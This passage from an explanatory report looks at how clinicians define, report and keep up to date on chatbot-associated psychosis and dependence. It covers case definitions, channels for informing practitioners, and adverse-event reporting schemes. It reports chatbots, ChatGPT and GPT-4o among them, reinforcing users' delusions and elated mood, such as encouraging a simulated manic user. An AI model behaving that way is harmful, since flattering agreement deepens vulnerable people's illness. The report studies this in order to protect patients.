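American doctors were also already reporting certain diseases and unusual clusters to state health departments, and some states soon made reporting the vaping illness compulsory. The departments passed their cases to the CDC, which had the authority and staff to set one definition for the whole country. By contrast, nobody has to report cases of chatbot delusions or unhealthy chatbot dependence to any authority, and no agency is in charge of counting them.

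A laboratory marker matters less for speed than for correcting mistakes. The investigators sent the alert and wrote the definition before they had a marker, working by excluding other causes. The marker later let them correct themselves because it separated the dangerous products from the rest. No blood test will ever show that a chatbot caused a delusion, but clinicians can have a word-for-word record of the exposure if the patient is willing to share it, which the lung doctors did not have.

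A working definition for AI-associated psychosis could use the same two levels, though psychiatrists would have to agree on the details. A confirmed case might require new or worse delusions during heavy chatbot use, a chat log in which the chatbot supports them, and no intoxication, earlier psychosis or severe loss of sleep. If any of those last three were present, the case would be "probable". The Danish man would probably count as confirmed and the woman who looked for her brother as probable. The definition would be for counting cases, not for choosing a treatment.

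### Five ways to reach practitioners

Health alerts are the fastest official channel for news of a hazard, but the people who need that news also get it in other ways.

| Channel | Speed | Reach | Correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health alert | Days | Most clinicians in a state or country | The agency sends a new alert |
| Continuously updated guideline | Weeks to months | Clinicians who look it up | The editors change the text and date the change |
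| Case-based video mentoring | Weeks to start, then weekly | A few dozen people per group | Specialists correct themselves at the next session |
| Professional network | Days | Members, who are already interested | Informal and patchy |
| Press | Days | Everyone, including patients | Few readers ever see it |

In a "living" guideline, each recommendation is revised when new evidence arrives, without waiting for a new edition. The World Health Organization ran one on COVID-19 drugs. In November 2020 it advised against remdesivir for hospital patients, and in April 2022, after more trials, it suggested the drug for people with mild illness at the highest risk of getting worse. This approach works well when trials keep coming in. A living guideline on chatbot harms would have hardly any trials to add. Its editors could still keep the facts about products up to date, which isn't possible with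 England's school guidance because it is revised yearly.

Project ECHO is the best-known form of case-based video mentoring. Sanjeev Arora, a liver specialist in New Mexico, began it in 2003 because patients with hepatitis C waited months to see him. Every week or so, community clinicians present anonymized cases to specialists by video and get advice on treatment. In 2011 Arora and his colleagues reported that community clinicians had cured 58.2% of 261 patients, compared with 57.5% of 146 patients at the university clinic. The study did not randomly assign patients, so differences between the two groups could hide a gap in quality of care.

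A randomized trial of an ECHO program on autism, with 148 primary care clinicians at ten sites, was less encouraging. The clinicians gained knowledge and confidence, but they did not screen more children for autism or treat more of the conditions that often go with it. Results were much the same for school staff who took gatekeeper training.

The difference between the two studies may come from what the clinicians could offer afterwards. Those in New Mexico could prescribe a drug that cured people, with an expert checking each case. A group on chatbot harms, like the small one Torous helped to run, would be more like the autism program. It would still have an advantage over a course because a member who had heard a false claim about a product could have it corrected at the next meeting.

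Professional networks are quick, but their members are a poor sample of the profession. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (2026) reports 97 responses from January and February. Most respondents rejected AI psychosis as a separate diagnosis but took the concerns behind it seriously. A third had met patients who used AI for their mental health, which seems low for members of a digital psychiatry society.

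The press was still faster than the official channels. In January 2026 the New York Times gathered the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), a summary for people who run mental health services. Most of what they described was harmful. No professional body or government agency had asked so many clinicians for their cases, so managers learned from a newspaper what was happening in clinics like their own.

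### Where a professional can report a case

There still appears to be no scheme that invites clinicians, teachers and social workers to report harm from ordinary chatbots and follows up their reports. Anyone can complain to the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes such complaints, including one from a woman whose son had a "delusional breakdown". The commission can investigate a company, but it has no role in determining whether a patient's illness came from the chatbot, drugs or both.

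Medicines regulators do ask for professionals' judgment. Doctors can report problems with drugs and medical devices through the Yellow Card scheme in Britain and MedWatch in the United States. Some health software counts as a device, but companies don't sell ChatGPT or companion apps as medical devices, so a therapist worried about Callum's app would have no obvious form to fill in. The Human Line Project takes accounts from users and families but doesn't examine anybody.

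Britain set up the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide had injured thousands of babies. Doctors need only suspect a harm to report it, and the regulator looks for patterns across reports. A scheme for chatbot harm could work the same way. Reports would need to include the product and version, the dates, and other circumstances, such as lost sleep, drugs or an earlier diagnosis. The form should also cover non-psychiatric harms, because a teacher may have more to report about fake nudes than about delusions.

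Such reports could show whether cases cluster after an update or around one app, but not how common the harm is, since nobody would know how many cases went unreported. Olisaeloka and colleagues want companies to report adverse events after release, which would add usage figures that professionals don't have. But companies would then be reporting on themselves, so a regulator would need reports from both companies and professionals.

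### Which knowledge lasts

The woman in Pierre and colleagues' report went back to ChatGPT after she left the hospital. Her account had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, her delusions returned after she lost sleep because of a flight. She had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. In those few months, a warning about how ChatGPT behaved had become less accurate, but the warning about her sleep still applied.

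Research on products goes out of date in the same way. Bergson and colleagues, who searched the Vanderbilt records, note that 24 of their 28 cases came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. This is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it looks, because more than half of the search period came after the release and many more people were using chatbots by then. They also cite simulations in which GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 Instant too.

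Even within one month, it matters which report of a study a practitioner reads. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* reported on a study that *JAMA Psychiatry* had published in March 2026. PsyPost's *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* covered the same study. A therapist who saw only that headline couldn't tell what the free version was being compared with, and might well conclude that patients who use the paid version are safe.

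Østergaard's *Chatbots and delusions*, from the second half of 2025, is a fair test of how well early advice holds up. He had opened a free ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least mildly manic. The chatbot encouraged him, helped him write a flirtatious message to a waitress and drafted a pitch for a cryptocurrency tied to the planets. He acknowledged that this was a single conversation and he might have led the chatbot on. The table compares his main statements with what was known in December 2026.

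| Statement in 2025 | December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT reinforces an elated mood | Out of date until somebody repeats the test, because OpenAI has changed the models |
| Chatbots may drive mania as well as delusions, but this is a hypothesis | Still unproven, though the Danish man's final diagnosis was mania |
| A conversation that runs through the night can worsen mania through lost sleep | Still sound, and long-standing knowledge about mania supports it |
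| People with psychotic or bipolar illness, or a family history of severe mental illness, should be very careful | Still sensible, but the Danish man had neither |
| Governments should require psychological safety tests before release | Still mostly undone, though some US states now regulate companion chatbots |

The claim about a named product has held up worst. The advice to vulnerable people is still sound but now looks incomplete, since a clinician who warned only those with a family history would not have warned the Danish man. The point about sleep has needed no revision, and it is the only one Østergaard could have made before chatbots existed.

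A trainer could use this pattern to decide what to put in the course. Questions about sleep, what the chatbot has replaced and how the person is coping belong there, and the course might then last for years. Claims about what a particular app does belong on a separate sheet with a date and a version number, and someone has to be responsible for discarding it when it goes out of date. For Callum's therapist, the sheet might have an entry on the app that messages him at ten. If the company stops sending those messages, the entry will be wrong, but she can still ask him what time he got to sleep.
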